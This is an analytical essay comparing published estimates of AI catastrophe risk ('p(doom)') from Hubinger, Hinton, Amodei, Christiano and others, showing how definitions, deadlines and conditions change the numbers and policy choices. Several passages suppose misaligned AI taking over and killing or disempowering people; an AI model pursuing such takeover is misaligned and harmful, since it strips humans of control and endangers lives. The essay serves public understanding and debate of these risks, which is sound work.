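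Some of the coverage altered Hubinger's claim. Shendruk gives his deadline as 2030, but Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The end of the decade, around 2030, was Coxon's deadline. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gives the figure as 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the post she reproduces. Hubinger didn't say whether he meant the risk without safeguards, which people can lower by adding them, or the risk that remains after the safeguards he expects.

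Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair because Hubinger was also worried about later models, not the ones people were using. However, nobody can opt out of a superintelligence the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane.

### The public figures side by side

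News reports soon put Hubinger's number next to other people's. The table shows the details reported for each. "Not given" means these reports included no deadline or condition, though the speaker may have given one elsewhere.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Not given |
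| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 10–20% | Human extinction in one report, AI "taking over" in another | 30 years in one report | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%; also reported as 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Not given |
| Elon Musk, xAI's founder | About 20%; also reported as 10–30% | "Doom", not defined | Not given | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | Not given | Not given |
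| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | Not given | Not given |

Only Hubinger gave both an outcome and a deadline for his figure in his own words. The outcome attached to Hinton's figure differs between reports. Axios describes his 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction. The JLW Newsletter (2026), an anonymous and weaker source, quotes him as telling the BBC that this was the chance "of it taking over", and adds a 30-year horizon. If Hinton meant takeover, and if Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of extinction by that route is 2.5% to 5%.

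Without a deadline, Yampolskiy's 99.99% can be consistent with Hubinger's 10%. Someone who thought AI carried a 10% risk of doom every decade would put the chance of doom within about 870 years at 99.99%. Yampolskiy presumably expects it much sooner, but readers can't tell that from the number alone.

LeCun's comparison leaves out even more, because nobody can turn it into a probability without knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Shendruk argues that all such figures are meaningless, but makes them slightly harder to interpret by defining p(doom) as the probability of extinction and then including Amodei's 10% to 25%.

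### One person, four values of p(doom)

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how far apart one person's answers can be, even when given all at once. He wrote them down because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he mentioned on a podcast. The estimates divide the future into five groups that don't overlap.

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% |
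| AI doesn't take over, but most people die anyway | 9% |
| The future goes irreversibly wrong in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano's estimates for deaths and irreversible damage cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. The two takeover rows add up to his 22% estimate for AI takeover, with 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for that AI's successors. A journalist could correctly have reported any of four numbers as his p(doom).

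| If "doom" means that... | Add up | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| an AI takeover kills most people | 11 | 11% |
| most people die | 11 + 9 | 20% |
| AI takes over | 11 + 11 | 22% |
| humanity's future is irreversibly damaged | 11 + 11 + 9 + 15 | 46% |

Christiano said to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, so the difference between 20% and 22% is too small to matter. He also said that only the 15% had much to do with his job. The gap between 11% and 46% comes entirely from how doom is defined.

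Christiano told a reader that by "most" he meant more than half, so none of the four figures on his list can be compared directly with Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans. He also admitted to a shortcut in the 46%. He had counted the whole 9% as irreversible damage because he assumed that mass death without a takeover was about as likely as extinction without one. By Bostrom's definition, a war that killed 60% of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. If survivors recovered in a third of the futures that make up the 9%, the total would fall from 46% to 43%.

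One reader replied with his own estimates of 31% for doom, 36% for a fine result, and 33% for outcomes that fitted none of his categories. By including that last group, he was unusually frank in admitting that his list of outcomes may be wrong. His p(doom) could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 64%, depending on how much of the 33% would count as doom.

### Christiano's numbers in the autumn of 2026

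By November Christiano was giving different figures for different questions again, this time to much larger audiences.

| Where | Outcome | Within | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| Statement, September | The same | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Toronto lectures, November | AI takeover | 3 years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
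| Toronto lectures, November | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | 1 year | None | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by an AI takeover, Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

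The 20% is higher than the podcast's 10% at least partly because it also covers people being dead or unable to live normally because of a failed takeover or as collateral damage. The podcast figure is vaguer than the headline about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, took "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to mean about 10%. Yet the 4% from September also fits those words, since it is closer in ratio to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). Christiano had probably become more worried, but the September and podcast figures don't show by how much. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

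Reporters dropped other qualifications. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) opened with a coin toss over "the next year or so", but Christiano's was for three years of the fastest possible development. Wells wrote in a subheading that AI would "probably" kill most of us. If about half of takeovers would kill most people, as Christiano thought in 2023, an even chance of takeover implies about a 25% chance that most people are killed.

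The most quoted line from Toronto included no percentage. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano told the audience that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause need not be more likely than all the others combined. Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for about one death in five. So for an American with average prospects, the statement would be true if the chance of dying in an AI accident were somewhat above 20%, which is alarming but much less so than the statement sounds.

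### Can p(doom) be 20% and existential catastrophe 90%?

One LessWrong contributor argued that the gap between the definitions could be much wider than Christiano's, and that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90% to 98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

Like Greenblatt's, the argument starts from the premise that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. It might well leave them the solar system, but probably not a large share of the billions of galaxies within reach. People would then probably survive but lose nearly everything else. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone or doing something comparably awful, and a 70% to 78% chance of taking the universe and leaving people in peace, the chance of one or the other is 90% to 98%. The contributor suspected that some people quote a low p(doom), which is fairly easy to defend, and let listeners assume that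 the other 80% of futures go well.

Several readers objected that hardly anyone uses the words this way. Most people judge the future against what they have now, so they don't see failing to acquire distant galaxies as doom or an existential risk. A country that calls a war "existential" means that the war might destroy it, and people would feel misled if it meant only that the country might not grow. One reader said he cared about doom but not about existential risk, because he thought AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would.

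The objection is valid as a point about language, but it doesn't change the forecast, since a future in which AI takes nearly everything is equally likely whatever people call it. The contributor replied that people who expect different futures have to use words with the same meanings, or they can't find out what they disagree about.

Two other objections concern the forecast. Some readers thought an AI powerful enough to take most of the universe was very unlikely to respect our borders and would more likely wipe us out. If so, p(doom) would be closer to 90%. Another thought that an AI willing to spare the solar system must have at least some human values, and would therefore do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The outcome might then not be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test. So the 70-point gap exists only for someone who thinks AI would care about people enough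 to spare them but too little to make good use of everything else. That view is coherent, and Christiano's belief that AI might care slightly about people makes it more plausible, but it is narrower than the phrase "perfectly compatible" suggests.

### Whether to exchange such numbers at all

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help, because it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She also thinks the guesses distract people from present harms. Her examples include an 86-year-old woman who lost almost $1 million to scammers using a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, and a child struck by a self-driving car.

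The engineer Jake Gold is more concerned about how people interpret the number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he observes that most people, including journalists, will take "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event.

Harford asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or build a reputation, and sometimes to save their lives. He tells of an astrologer who accurately predicted a death at the court of Louis XI, after which the king planned to execute him. When the king asked him to foretell his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king. Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power in careful detail, but didn't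 seriously consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about preventing AI from killing everyone.

The mainframe story is the best of these arguments because it applies even if the p(doom) estimate is right. Someone who knew for certain that p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for a pandemic, a rogue model or a slow loss of human influence.

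Christiano made a modest case for his percentages in September, writing that they stated his subjective beliefs, did not come from a model, and conveyed "roughly how big I think the problem is". They are useful because they give readers something definite to disagree with. He had written of a "meaningful risk" in "the very near term", and without the footnote giving 4% in a year, some readers would have guessed he meant 50% and others one in a thousand.

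People who decline to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. Nobody has data on repeated nuclear wars between great powers, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one, and any amount implies some view of the danger. Shendruk's advice to worry more about present harms also depends on a forecast, which may be correct, that the chance of extinction is very low or that nobody can do much about it.

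Neither side was careful enough with Gold's point about expertise. Hubinger's job gives him good evidence about one step in the argument, whether anybody at Anthropic knows how to align a superintelligence. It gives him no special knowledge of how governments will react or how an AI would reach the last survivors of a pandemic. His 10% estimate depends on all of these. The number got the headlines, but his statement that Anthropic has no plan is the stronger evidence in his post because it depends only on the first.

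Coxon had claimed that people at the companies believed AI could kill everyone, but a reader could have dismissed this as exaggeration by someone who was leaving. Hubinger, who was staying, confirmed the claim and gave a number indicating how strongly he believed it. The number is still evidence of what the people building AI think, which a voter or senator can reasonably want to know even if those people are wrong.

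### When the definition changes a decision

Suppose a government accepts Christiano's 2023 figures and can fund only one of three projects, whose effects are invented here for illustration. Better defences against pandemics and war would halve the 9% chance that most people die without an AI takeover. Alignment research would cut the chance of a takeover by a quarter, from 22% to 16.5%, and the chance of mass death from a takeover by the same proportion. Safeguards against a permanent dictatorship and similar disasters would halve the 15% chance of those outcomes.

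| Project | Fall in the chance that most people die | Fall in the chance of irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against pandemics and war | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Alignment research | 2.75 points | 5.5 points |
| Safeguards against permanent dictatorship | 0 points | 7.5 points |

A minister who cares only about keeping people alive today should choose the first project, while one who cares mainly about the far future should choose the third and would rank all three in the opposite order. Being told that "p(doom)" would fall by five points would not help either of them choose. A minister who cares about both whether and how people live would also see some value in the third project, since most people would rather not live under a dictatorship.

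The definition matters much less when one measure reduces every danger by the same proportion, because both ministers would then want it if it had no downside. Slowing AI development might be such a measure, but it does have a downside. About 60 million people die each year, so if a ten-year delay postponed medical advances that would have prevented a fifth of those deaths, 120 million more people would die.

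Suppose the delay also halved the danger. With Christiano's 20% chance that most people die, the delay would save more than 400 million lives in expectation, so someone who cares about people alive now should support it. But suppose a researcher reports a p(doom) of 20% and means a takeover that nearly everyone survives, with only a 2% chance that most people die. Halving the 2% would save at most 82 million lives, fewer than would be lost to the delay, so the same person should oppose the delay even though the reported p(doom) is still 20%. Someone who cares mainly about the far future should favour the delay in both cases, because ten years is very short compared with the time that humanity might have, and a takeover could deprive humanity of nearly all of it.

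### What the public is worried about

The September posts reached a public already uneasy about AI. Axios noted that Americans were souring on it over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

So answers to general questions about AI are a poor guide to what people think about extinction. If a pollster asked whether AI was developing too fast, Hubinger could say yes because he fears superintelligence, and an illustrator could say yes because she has lost her clients.

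A question about human survival would come closer, but asking only how concerned people are wouldn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can reasonably be very concerned, while someone who thinks it is 30% may be more worried about a sick child.
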